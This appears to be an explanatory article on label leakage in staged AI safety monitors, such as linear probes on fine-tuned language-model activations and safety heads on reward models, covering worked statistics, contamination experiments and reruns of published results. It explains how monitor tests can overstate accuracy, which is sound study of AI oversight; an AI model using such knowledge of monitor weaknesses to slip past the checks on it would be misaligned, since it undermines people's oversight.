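# Label leakage in safety probes trained on representations already fit to the same labels

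## Safety monitors built in stages

A safety monitor scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states for harm or misbehaviour. A company that runs a chatbot may use one to catch a request for help with a cyberattack before the chatbot answers it. Developers often build a monitor in two stages, first training or adapting a large neural network and then training a much smaller model on the numbers the network computes. Both stages usually need labelled examples, such as prompts that people or another model have marked "harmful" or "harmless". Good labels are expensive, so developers tend to use the same ones in both stages.

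Label leakage is the use of a test example's label, or the label of a near-copy, anywhere in building the system under test. It usually makes a monitor look more accurate in testing than it will be on new cases. Leakage is also common well beyond AI safety. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects 20 reviews that found leakage across 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers in all. In a monitor built in stages, a tester who checks only the last stage can miss leakage in an earlier one.

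### Models, probes and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation. The final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, computes 4,096 numbers per token.

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the activations 2 and −1 and the weights 0.5 and −1, the score is 2. A higher score means the probe rates the input as more likely to be harmful. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a six-layer classifier on LLaMA's 4,096 activations for the last token of each prompt, without changing LLaMA's own weights.

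Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on new examples. For instance, a model can be trained on prompts labeled harmful or harmless until it predicts the labels well. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers to compare with their probes. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a linear classifier and trained the whole model.

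A reward model scores how good a response is. Its training data are preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, use the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the model so that the choices raters actually made become more probable under the formula.

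Developers fit each of these systems on training data and measure how well it works on held-out test data. They use a third portion, the validation data, to choose between versions. *Safety Beyond the Interface* uses a split of 80%, 10% and 10%. When examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. With 1,000 examples split into five parts, or folds, a developer trains five times on 800 examples, tests each time on the 200 left out, and combines the five results.

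Researchers usually summarize a monitor's accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. For example, if a monitor gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless prompts scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

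To act on the scores, an operator also needs a threshold above which the monitor flags a prompt. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the same example catches one of the two harmful prompts and wrongly flags one of the two harmless ones, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) is 50%. Operators want a far lower rate, since even 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) sets the threshold using a reserved set of harmless prompts, at the lowest score that at most 1% of them reached.

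A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, where a model's answer could lead to serious harm, and reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on test data quite unlike the training data. Their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Two pipelines

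In the first pipeline, a developer fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 labelled prompts. She then runs the same prompts through the fine-tuned model, stores the activations of one layer, and trains a linear probe on those activations with the same labels. Once the monitor is deployed, each new prompt passes through the model once, and the probe turns the activations into a score. The fine-tuned model is the first stage, the probe is the second, and the activations passed between them are the representation.

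The labels can also be preferences. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used six training methods to tune three small open models on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers. They then trained linear probes on each model's activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. They wanted to learn how tuning rearranges a model's internals, but they tuned first and probed second, as one would when building a monitor in stages.

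In the second pipeline, the first stage is a reward model, and a safety classifier takes its score or its last layer of activations as input. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a public example with a safety component. Wang and colleagues froze the reward model of Dong and colleagues, which is built on Llama-3 8B, and fitted a linear layer on its final activations. The layer has 19 outputs, each predicting one kind of rating. One predicts the safe-or-unsafe label in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to risky questions, while others predict helpfulness or verbosity. A small network called the gating layer sets the weight of each output based on the prompt, so that safety can count more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. The linear layer and the gating layer both belong to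 the second stage because they learn from what the frozen reward model computes.

The main reason to build monitors in stages is to save computation. A separate language model that checks every prompt has to process all the text again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the added computation at about 25% when Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku screens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. In their tests, linear probes with almost no added computation performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining just the last layer of a large model did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25%. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a million times less computation than language-model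 monitors of similar accuracy. Google and Anthropic have also built monitors to save computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google's probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a redesign cut the added computation from 23.7% to about 1%.

Some of these systems are also "two-stage" in another sense, because they run a low-compute filter on every live prompt and pass doubtful cases to a model that uses more compute. Label leakage concerns the sequence of training steps rather than the sequence of checks, and a monitor with a single check can have several training steps.

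Reuse also reduces the compute needed for development. Wang and colleagues computed the reward model's activations once, saved them, and fitted the linear layer by ordinary regression on a CPU. When the second stage takes so little compute, developers are tempted to refit and retest it repeatedly, but few want to repeat the much more demanding first stage. Five-fold cross-validation of a probe takes five small regressions, while cross-validating the whole of the first pipeline requires fine-tuning a language model five times.

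### What a fair test requires

A test of a staged monitor is fair if the labels of the test examples and their near-copies have not influenced either stage or any choice between versions. This applies Kapoor and Narayanan's general rule for machine learning, that training and test data must stay separate through all pre-processing, modelling and evaluation. Their list of violations includes having duplicates or samples from the same patient in both the training and test sets, and selecting input features on the full dataset.

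For a safety monitor, a near-copy may be a paraphrase of a prompt, or the same jailbreak template (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) with a different question inside. A search for identical text finds only some of these near-copies. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* uses training, calibration and evaluation prompts that share no exact text, which rules out duplicates but not paraphrases.

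Choosing between versions of a probe is easy to overlook as a source of leakage because it doesn't feel like training. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 from 80 layers by cross-validation. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many random starting points, found large differences between them, and could pick out better ones. A developer who makes such a choice by looking at test scores has used the test labels, and the chosen version's score will be partly luck. Kramár and colleagues put each prompt in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and set their thresholds on the validation data.

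Some designs use labels several times before producing the final classifier. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trained a probe on every layer of a frozen model, kept the neurons with the largest probe weights, and trained a classifier on them. It tuned that classifier with cross-validation. This is a suitable way to tune the classifier, but it can't also test the whole monitor if the same examples were used to select the neurons, because the labels in each held-out fold would already have influenced the selection.

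Fine-tuning creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose the developer with 1,000 labelled prompts has fine-tuned her model on all of them. She divides the stored activations into five folds and tests each fold of 200 with a probe trained on the other 800. She computes the mean and spread for rescaling the activations from the training portion only, as *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) does, and chooses the probe's settings without using the 200. No probe learns from a label in its own test fold, so she has cross-validated the probe correctly.

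The cross-validation is still not a fair test of the monitor, because the model learned from all 1,000 labels before the developer drew the first fold. Fine-tuning tends to move each example's activations towards the side of its label, so the activations of the 200 "held-out" prompts already contain information about their labels. Every fold has this defect, so repeating the procedure with new random folds would not fix it, and close agreement among the five scores is not evidence that the test is fair. A colleague would not find the mistake by reading the probe's code either, because the code begins with a file of activations. The cross-validation would have been fair if the developer had used the frozen base model and nobody had trained that model on those prompts earlier.

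### Wrong scores and worse monitors

An example is "seen" if its label was used to train the first stage, and "unseen" otherwise. The problems that seen examples cause depend on where they appear.

If the test set includes examples whose labels were used to fit the representations, the reported score overstates the monitor's accuracy in use. The monitor itself may be sound, and testing it again on unseen examples corrects the score without any retraining.

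If the second stage is trained on the same examples as the first, the monitor itself may be worse. Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of its own training pairs correctly but only 80% of new ones, and a developer trains a second stage to weigh the reward model's score against a keyword filter. Trained on those same pairs, the second stage learns a weight suited to a score that is right 95% of the time. In deployment the score is right only 80% of the time, so the second stage gives it too much weight. A test on unseen examples measures the resulting performance accurately, but the developer has to retrain the second stage to improve it.

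ArmoRM meets the condition for this second kind of damage. Wang and colleagues trained its gating layer on ten preference datasets, and Dong and colleagues list eight of them as training data for the underlying reward model. The overlap is no reason to doubt the published result, because it comes from a separate benchmark, RewardBench, where ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall and the original reward model scored 83.6. The second stage plainly helped, but it is an open question whether it would have helped more if the gating layer had been trained on pairs not used to train the reward model.

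A probe can also react to a giveaway phrase in the input, which is a separate problem from label leakage. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a harmless message about leaving through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Keeping test labels out of the first stage does not remove such cues, because they are in the text of a prompt whether or not anyone has labelled it.

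## Why a representation gives back the labels it was trained on

It is hard to tell how much leaked labels add to a real monitor's test score, because the model has also learned something real about harmful prompts. If the labels are instead assigned at random, there is no real pattern to learn, so any score above chance comes from the leak. For the same reason, shuffling the labels can serve as a check on a finished monitor.

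### Coin-flip labels

In a dataset of 1,000 examples, each has a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a fair coin flip and 200 input numbers drawn at random, independently of the label. No method can predict the labels of new examples made this way better than chance, so the correct AUROC is 0.5.

The first stage is a least-squares regression. It picks one weight for each of the 200 inputs to minimize the sum of squared differences between the examples' weighted sums and their 1,000 labels. An example's weighted sum is its fitted value, and the first stage passes on this single number as the representation.

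In least squares, each fitted value is also a weighted sum of the labels themselves. For example i,

fitted value of i = h × (label of i) + (a weighted sum of the other 999 labels).

The weight h, which statisticians call the leverage, depends only on the inputs. Its average across the examples is exactly p/n, the number of inputs divided by the number of examples, which here is 200/1,000 = 0.2. With random inputs, every example's leverage is close to that average, so we can use h = 0.2 for all of them.

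An example's own label therefore adds 0.2 to its fitted value if the label is positive and subtracts 0.2 if it is negative. The other 999 coin flips move the fitted value up or down at random, with an average effect of zero. The squared weights in any one fitted value add up to h, because fitting the fitted values again would not change them. The example's own label accounts for h² of that total, so the variance due to the other labels is h − h², or h(1 − h). For h = 0.2, the variance is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The positives centre on +0.2 and the negatives on −0.2, so the gap between them is 2h = 0.4, or one standard deviation.

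To get the AUROC, compare a random positive with a random negative. The difference between their two fitted values has a mean of 2h and a variance of 2h(1 − h), and it is close to normally distributed because it sums many small random terms. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

AUROC on seen examples = Φ(√(2h / (1 − h))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For h = 0.2 this is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. On new examples the regression scores 0.5, because their labels were not among the 1,000 it was fitted to.

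In the second stage, a developer splits the 1,000 fitted values into five folds, trains a probe on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The probe has a single input, so it can learn only a multiplier and a constant to add. The multiplier comes out close to 1. Because it is positive, the probe keeps the scores in the same order, and the AUROC in the held-out fold is still about 0.76. Using ten or a hundred folds would give the same result. To get about 0.5, the developer would have to refit the regression for each fold without that fold's labels.

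The error grows quickly as the first stage gets more inputs to fit with:

| Inputs (for 1,000 examples) | h | AUROC, seen examples | Positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate, seen examples | AUROC, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 9% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 95% | 0.50 |

On new examples, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 1% of the positives in every row. A developer who had results only for the seen examples might deploy the monitor in the last row with some confidence.

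With 1,000 inputs or more, the regression can normally reproduce all 1,000 labels exactly, so h is 1. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, well above that number, but this does not spoil the test when the model is frozen, because cross-validation refits the probe without the test fold. Developers can reduce h by penalising large weights or using more data. With 200 inputs, the AUROC on seen examples is 0.76 with 1,000 examples, 0.68 with 2,000 and 0.56 with 20,000.

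### What training does to a network's activations

Training pushes a fine-tuned language model in a similar direction, although the model has no single h and no formula this short describes it. The model's final layer is usually a simple linear classifier, and training adjusts the earlier layers until that classifier can separate the labels. Separating them is easiest when examples with the same label have similar activations.

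Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme case in 2020 and named it neural collapse. If training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, the last-layer activations of training examples with the same label tend to converge on a single point, the average for that label. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether new examples converge too. They measured how far activations lie from the average for their label, relative to how far the averages lie from one another, so zero means full collapse. They trained several standard image classifiers on five datasets until the training error reached zero. The measure fell close to zero on the training images in many but not all cases, and it never did on the test images.

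A probe cross-validated on fully collapsed training activations would score 100%, because every held-out example would sit at exactly the same point as the training examples with its label. That score would be no evidence of how the probe performs on new inputs. Hui and colleagues point out that one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set and behaves like a random function on everything else. Collapse also doesn't require meaningful labels. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites a 2021 experiment with random labels as support for the view that collapse can happen whatever the inputs are.

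A collapsed representation still keeps some information about the inputs beyond their training labels. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, into five pairs such as "airplane and dog", and trained a network on the merged labels until its representations collapsed into five clusters. Within each cluster they could still find two smaller ones. A linear probe trained on labels recovered from those smaller clusters sorted test images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy. A collapsed representation can therefore be useful for predicting things other than its training labels, but when a probe predicts the training labels themselves, its scores on the training examples are uninformative.

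Language models fine-tuned in the ordinary way probably stop well short of neural collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to recognise toxic comments and, separately, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They also fine-tuned image models on two other datasets. Neural collapse did not seem to occur in any of the four cases over the usual number of passes through the data. They had expected it, and had hoped that the difference between collapsed training examples and uncollapsed new ones would explain why retraining the last layer on held-out data helps. They concluded that it helps mainly because the groups in the held-out data are better balanced.

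*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) documents a milder change, using BERT models of five sizes fine-tuned on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. For each task, the paper measures the distances between clusters of examples with different labels in the training set and in the test set, then correlates the two sets of distances. For a small BERT, the correlations on the four tasks that could be measured were between 0.82 and 0.96 before fine-tuning and between 0.44 and 0.78 afterwards. The training examples had therefore become a poorer guide to where new examples would fall. Test accuracy still rose on most of the tasks, so the model had also learned something that held for new examples.

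Label leakage can spoil a test even when the representations have not collapsed. In the coin-flip example with h = 0.2, the positives and negatives overlap heavily, yet the AUROC is too high by 0.26. A developer who finds no collapse in a fine-tuned model has therefore ruled out only the worst case.

Probing an earlier layer may help somewhat. Hui and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer least. They call this result preliminary. Fine-tuning a whole model also changes its middle layers, so probing an early layer does not make it safe to test on seen examples.

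### Probing a network that has memorised its labels

In a paper on linear probes, Alain and Bengio set aside networks that had fitted random labels because they thought probe measurements there would be "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) quote this remark and test it in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the labels of between 20% and 100% of the training images, depending on the run, with random ones, and trained most of their networks until they fitted the altered labels almost perfectly. These networks did badly on test images with correct labels.

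The researchers then found the directions in which each class's training examples varied most in each layer's activations. Their probe assigned a test image to the class whose directions lay closest to the image's activations. For all but one of the networks they tried, the probe was more accurate than the network on correctly labelled test images in at least one layer, even when they built the probe from the altered labels. In the best case, a network trained on pictures of clothing, the probe was nearly three times as accurate. The hidden layers had kept usable information about the true classes that the network's output did not reflect.

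This does not make a leaky test valid. Ketha and Ramaswamy could measure what the layers retained only because they scored their probes on images the network had not trained on. Alain and Bengio's warning holds for scores on the memorised examples, where a probe could do well simply by recovering the random labels, but it is too strong as a claim about the representation itself.

### When only part of the test set is seen

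Often only some of the test examples took part in training the first stage, perhaps because two public datasets overlap. The reported accuracy is then a weighted average:

reported accuracy = q × (accuracy on seen examples) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on unseen examples),

where q is the share of test examples that are seen.

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned language models on general instructions mixed with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. After training on each leaked question three times, Llama-3 answered 92.1% of those questions correctly, against 66.9% of other MMLU questions. If 30% of a test set had leaked, the reported accuracy would be 0.3 × 92.1% + 0.7 × 66.9%, or about 74.5%, which is about 7.6 points above the model's accuracy on new questions.

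Both accuracies in the formula must belong to the same finished model. A version of Llama-3 that Chai and colleagues trained without any MMLU questions got 54.9% of the unseen questions right, so training on some MMLU questions improved accuracy on others by 12 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, training on some of the questions raised accuracy on the others from 45.2% to 92.8%. Chai and colleagues count this gain as contamination too, because a benchmark is supposed to measure general ability. But a safety monitor is meant to learn from labelled prompts how to judge similar new ones, so the gain is real as long as live prompts resemble the benchmark. If the model has picked up some quirk in how the benchmark was written, the gain will disappear in use, and a test on unseen examples from the same benchmark will not reveal the problem.

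Removing suspect examples lowers q but may not bring it to zero. Chai and colleagues extend the formula to a test set filtered by a detector that guesses which examples a model has trained on. The detector they tried missed about 14% of seen examples and wrongly discarded 10% of unseen ones. Suppose half the test set is seen, and accuracy is 90% on seen examples and 50% on unseen ones. Without a filter, the reported accuracy is 70%. After filtering, about 13% of the remaining examples are still seen, and the reported accuracy is about 55%, five points above the accuracy on unseen examples.

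The same averaging works for the false-positive rate, with q as the share of harmless test examples that are seen. For the AUROC it is only approximate, because the AUROC compares pairs of examples and some pairs mix seen and unseen. In the coin-flip example with half the examples seen, the weighted average and the exact calculation both give about 0.63. The averaging fails if the seen examples are concentrated in one class. For example, a developer might reuse the harmful prompts from fine-tuning and collect new harmless ones for the test. With coin-flip labels, that arrangement alone gives an AUROC of about 0.62.

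### Repetition, size and timing

In the coin-flip example the leak grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of examples. Experiments on language models show the same pattern, and they add the number of times a model trains on each example. Chai and colleagues trained on the leaked MMLU questions one, three or five times. Each cell gives the accuracy on seen questions, then on unseen ones:

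| Model | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7% / 49.2% | 89.2% / 47.5% | 99.5% / 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.5% / 73.5% | 90.5% / 74.4% | 98.1% / 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.4% / 66.3% | 92.1% / 66.9% | 99.2% / 64.1% |

Some of these gaps are a few points wider because the seen questions were easier. Mistral without any leak scored 45.1% on the questions that became "seen" and 40.6% on the others. Even so, accuracy on the seen questions climbs to nearly 100% by the fifth repetition, while accuracy on the unseen ones hardly moves. Zhou and Srikumar describe three to five passes over the same data as common practice in fine-tuning, so the middle and right-hand columns are the relevant ones for many monitors.

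In pretraining, where a model learns from an enormous body of general text, the effect can be much weaker. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added benchmark questions to the training text of small language models and compared the models' accuracy on those questions and on held-out ones. With 7 billion tokens of text and four copies of each question, the gap was 5 percentage points for a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. For a model with 350 million parameters, the gap grew from 11 points at four copies to 51 at 144. Training on more text reduced the gap. With twelve copies, the smallest model had an 18-point advantage when it trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and no measurable advantage at about 300. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated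 the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens. Four copies added about one point and 144 copies added 19.

Models can forget examples they saw earlier in training. When Bordt and colleagues trained a partly finished 7-billion-parameter model on benchmark questions four times, its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) varied when test questions and other texts were inserted. The finished model had not retained texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, while inserting them in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading the same material over the whole run.

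This is a problem for staged monitors. Fine-tuning on the safety labels is often the last training the first stage gets before someone trains a probe on its activations, so no later training weakens what it learned from the labels. The dataset is also small and the model is large. The reassuring pretraining results therefore apply mainly to labelled prompts that were in the base model's original training text.

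It also matters whether those prompts appeared with their labels. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) studied leaked translation tests and reports that, when a text and its translation leaked together, scores rose on average with the number of copies. Extra copies of only the text, or only the translation, made little difference. By analogy, a base model trained on jailbreak prompts without harmful-or-harmless labels should be a much smaller concern, although translation is a rather different task from classification.

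The evidence on near-copies is mixed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition maths problems. Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and reached its ceiling at around 100. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers erased the whole gain. But in Chai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3 kept nearly all of its advantage on reworded questions, with 90.1% correct against 92.1% on the originals after three repetitions. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had to write out long solutions from memory, which one changed word can disrupt, while Chai and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models on questions with short answers. A monitor that learns a one-word label for each prompt is more like Chai and colleagues' models,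 so paraphrases are likely to leak.

Accuracy may also understate what a model has stored. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, a single copy of the test set increased the probability most models assigned to the correct solutions, long before they could produce them. A probe reads activations rather than answers, so it could plausibly detect memorization too weak to change what the model writes, but none of these experiments tested a probe.

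Leakage can also lower a score. Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word refers to, in one format and then tested them on the same questions in another. The models did worse on those questions than on ones they had never trained on. A developer who fine-tunes with one prompt format and extracts activations with another therefore can't assume that the reported score is an upper limit.

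### Shared training data and a new test set

The final score can still be right when both stages use the same training data. Suppose a developer has 1,200 labelled prompts and sets 200 aside before any training. She fine-tunes the model on the other 1,000, trains the probe on the same 1,000, and scores the finished monitor once on the 200. If the 200 contain no near-copies of the training prompts and come from the same source as future prompts, the score is an unbiased estimate of the monitor's accuracy.

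This is because the monitor is already fixed when it is tested on the 200 prompts. However it was trained, its expected accuracy on 200 random new prompts equals its true accuracy, which is its chance of classifying any one such prompt correctly. In the coin-flip example, if both stages trained on all 1,000 examples, the probe would look excellent on those examples, but on 1,000 new ones its AUROC would be between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of cases.

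A test on new prompts is less precise when it uses fewer prompts. If the monitor's true accuracy is 90%, a test on 200 new prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Cross-validating the probe on the 1,000 seen prompts would appear to cut that to about 1 point, but the estimate would be centered on the wrong value. Testing on new prompts also doesn't repair a probe that the shared training data has made worse.

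## Published results rerun without the leak

Measuring a leak with real rather than random labels requires rebuilding a published system and testing it on examples whose labels were not used in training. Of the systems retested this way, the most similar to a staged safety monitor is software that rates the quality of photographs and videos.

### Rating pictures and videos

*Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe, 2020) re-examined five systems that predict how highly people will rate a picture or video. Saupe had co-written the paper on one of them, DeepRN, and the team began investigating when they could not reproduce that paper's results.

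Four of the systems are built the same way as a probe on a fine-tuned model. The developers take a network that can already recognise objects and fine-tune it on people's average ratings. They run the images or video frames through the network, store the activations, and train a regression model on them to predict the same ratings. DeepRN is similar but uses a small neural network instead of the regression model.

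The usual score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings. It is 1 if the system puts the test images in the same order as the human raters, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Each rerun score below is an average over five random splits of the data:

| System | Test data | Published | Rerun with the leak | Rerun without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBIQ | LIVE-in-the-wild (photos) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
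| DeepBIQ | TID2013 (degraded photos) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| CNN-SVR | KoNViD-1k (videos) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| CNN-LSTM | KoNViD-1k (videos) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| MultiGAP-NRIQA | KADID-10k (degraded photos) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

DeepBIQ has the simplest leak. Its paper describes an 80/20 split for training and testing the regression model, but does not make clear whether the fine-tuning used the same split. Götz-Hahn and colleagues nearly matched the published scores when they fine-tuned the network on every image and held out a test set only for the regression. The scores fell to 0.76 and 0.64 when they set the test images aside before fine-tuning.

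DeepBIQ's code is not public, so the match is only circumstantial evidence that the original had this leak. The scores also suggest it, because the published score is higher on TID2013 than on LIVE-in-the-wild, while the score without the leak is lower on TID2013. TID2013 contains a few original pictures, each in many artificially degraded versions, so a network can easily memorise them but has little to generalise from.

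DeepBIQ still beat the best earlier method on ordinary photos, which had scored 0.68, but its corrected score on TID2013 is lower than an older method's 0.73.

The leak may not account for the whole drop, because the two reruns also differed in how long they trained. The clean run ended once validation accuracy stopped improving. The leaky run had no validation images and continued for 4,900 iterations, by which time the network classified every training image correctly.

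### Two leaks in the video systems

The reruns of the two video systems help separate these effects. CNN-SVR averages the activations over a video's frames and feeds the average to a regression model, while CNN-LSTM feeds the activations in frame order to a small sequence network. According to both papers, the developers set aside 240 of the 1,200 videos before fine-tuning. Götz-Hahn and colleagues found two leaks.

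One leak was in the validation data for the fine-tuning. An early version of the public code pooled frames from all 960 remaining videos and split them at random, so frames from the same video landed in both the training and the validation data. The network could recognise the validation videos, and its validation accuracy kept rising while it overfitted. The papers reported a validation accuracy above 95% for sorting frames into five quality classes. A correctly fine-tuned network reached 46.5% accuracy on test videos, compared with 41.1% for always guessing the most common class.

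The other leak arose because the developers apparently drew a new split of all 1,200 videos for the second stage. About 80% of the videos in each new test set had then already taken part in the fine-tuning. Götz-Hahn and colleagues tested each leak alone and both together. Each cell gives the rank correlation for CNN-SVR, then for CNN-LSTM:

| Fine-tuning | Test videos all unseen | About 80% of test videos seen |
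|---|---|---|
| Stopped correctly | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Overfitted | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.84 |

When fine-tuning stopped at the right point, including test videos in the fine-tuning data raised CNN-SVR's score by only 0.02 and CNN-LSTM's by 0.04. When the network was overfitted, the increases were 0.12 and 0.17. The same data-splitting mistake can therefore be almost harmless or very serious, depending on how closely the first stage has fitted its labels.

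The overfitted networks also did better on unseen videos, which surprised Götz-Hahn and colleagues, who had no explanation. The corrected fine-tuning may have stopped too early. The researchers give 0.67 as CNN-SVR's true performance because every step behind it was correct. But 0.73 is also a fair score for the overfitted version, since the test videos were new to both stages. On that reading, about 0.12 of CNN-SVR's 0.18 drop comes from test videos already used in training, and the rest is a real difference between the overfitted and corrected networks.

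The two papers also reported results without fine-tuning, which are a useful check because the ratings could not have influenced the activations. The reruns were close to these results, scoring 0.66 against the published 0.68 for CNN-SVR and 0.60 against 0.55 for CNN-LSTM. The leak therefore exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning, which is what a developer would care about most. Fine-tuning raised CNN-LSTM from 0.55 to 0.85 in the published scores but only from 0.60 to 0.63 in the clean reruns, a gain that might not be worth the computation.

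### Near-copies and an unexplained score

MultiGAP-NRIQA used the same split for both stages, but that split did not keep near-copies together. KADID-10k consists of 81 original pictures, each in 125 degraded versions, so a random split puts versions of the same picture on both sides. When Götz-Hahn and colleagues kept all versions of a picture together, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.81. Without fine-tuning it fell further, from 0.94 to 0.61, so near-copies can inflate a score even when the first stage never used the labels. On KonIQ-10k, a collection of ordinary photos where a random split is appropriate, the developer's code reproduced the published score.

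DeepRN's first author told the researchers who reran it that the network had been fine-tuned on all of KonIQ-10k, including the test images. They repeated this and got 0.888 at the end of training, against the published 0.92. Even on its own training images, the second stage's best score was only about 0.92. They concluded that the published result was wrong but that this leak alone could not account for it.

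Götz-Hahn and colleagues found the same mistake in an independent version of DeepBIQ online. Its author had split the data 80/20 separately for each stage. Each split was reasonable on its own, but because they differed, the second stage's validation set included images from the first stage's training set.

### Reward models and RewardBench

Removing a suspected leak slightly raised the scores in a case involving reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained two reward models on about 82,000 preference pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses to a prompt the higher score. The RewardBench team warned them, while they were writing their paper, that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

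The suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by the language model Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. A script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words flagged 5,402 training prompts that matched 673 RewardBench prompts. After Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, 445 training prompts still matched 460 RewardBench prompts.

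They then retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 pairs:

| Model | RewardBench average, before and after | Safety items, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 92.5 → 93.1 | 90.6 → 92.7 |
| 27 billion parameters | 93.8 → 94.3 | 92.0 → 93.0 |

Not every category improved. The smaller model lost 1.1 points on ordinary chat, and the larger one lost 1.5 on hard chat questions. Removing every pair with a matching prompt from all parts of the training data gave almost the same results.

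A reward model's label applies to a pair of responses, so a shared prompt may not help much. Suppose the training data contain a prompt with responses A and B and a label that prefers A. If RewardBench has the same prompt with responses C and D, the training label is little help in judging which of those is better. For Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote the responses, and scores from ArmoRM, the reward model described earlier, determined which was preferred. The overlapping pairs therefore had neither the benchmark's responses nor its labels. DeepBIQ's network, by contrast, was apparently fine-tuned on the test images and their ratings.

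Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflict with those in RewardBench, which would explain why the scores rose. They did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm this. With one retrained model of each size, gains of about half a point could also be due to chance.

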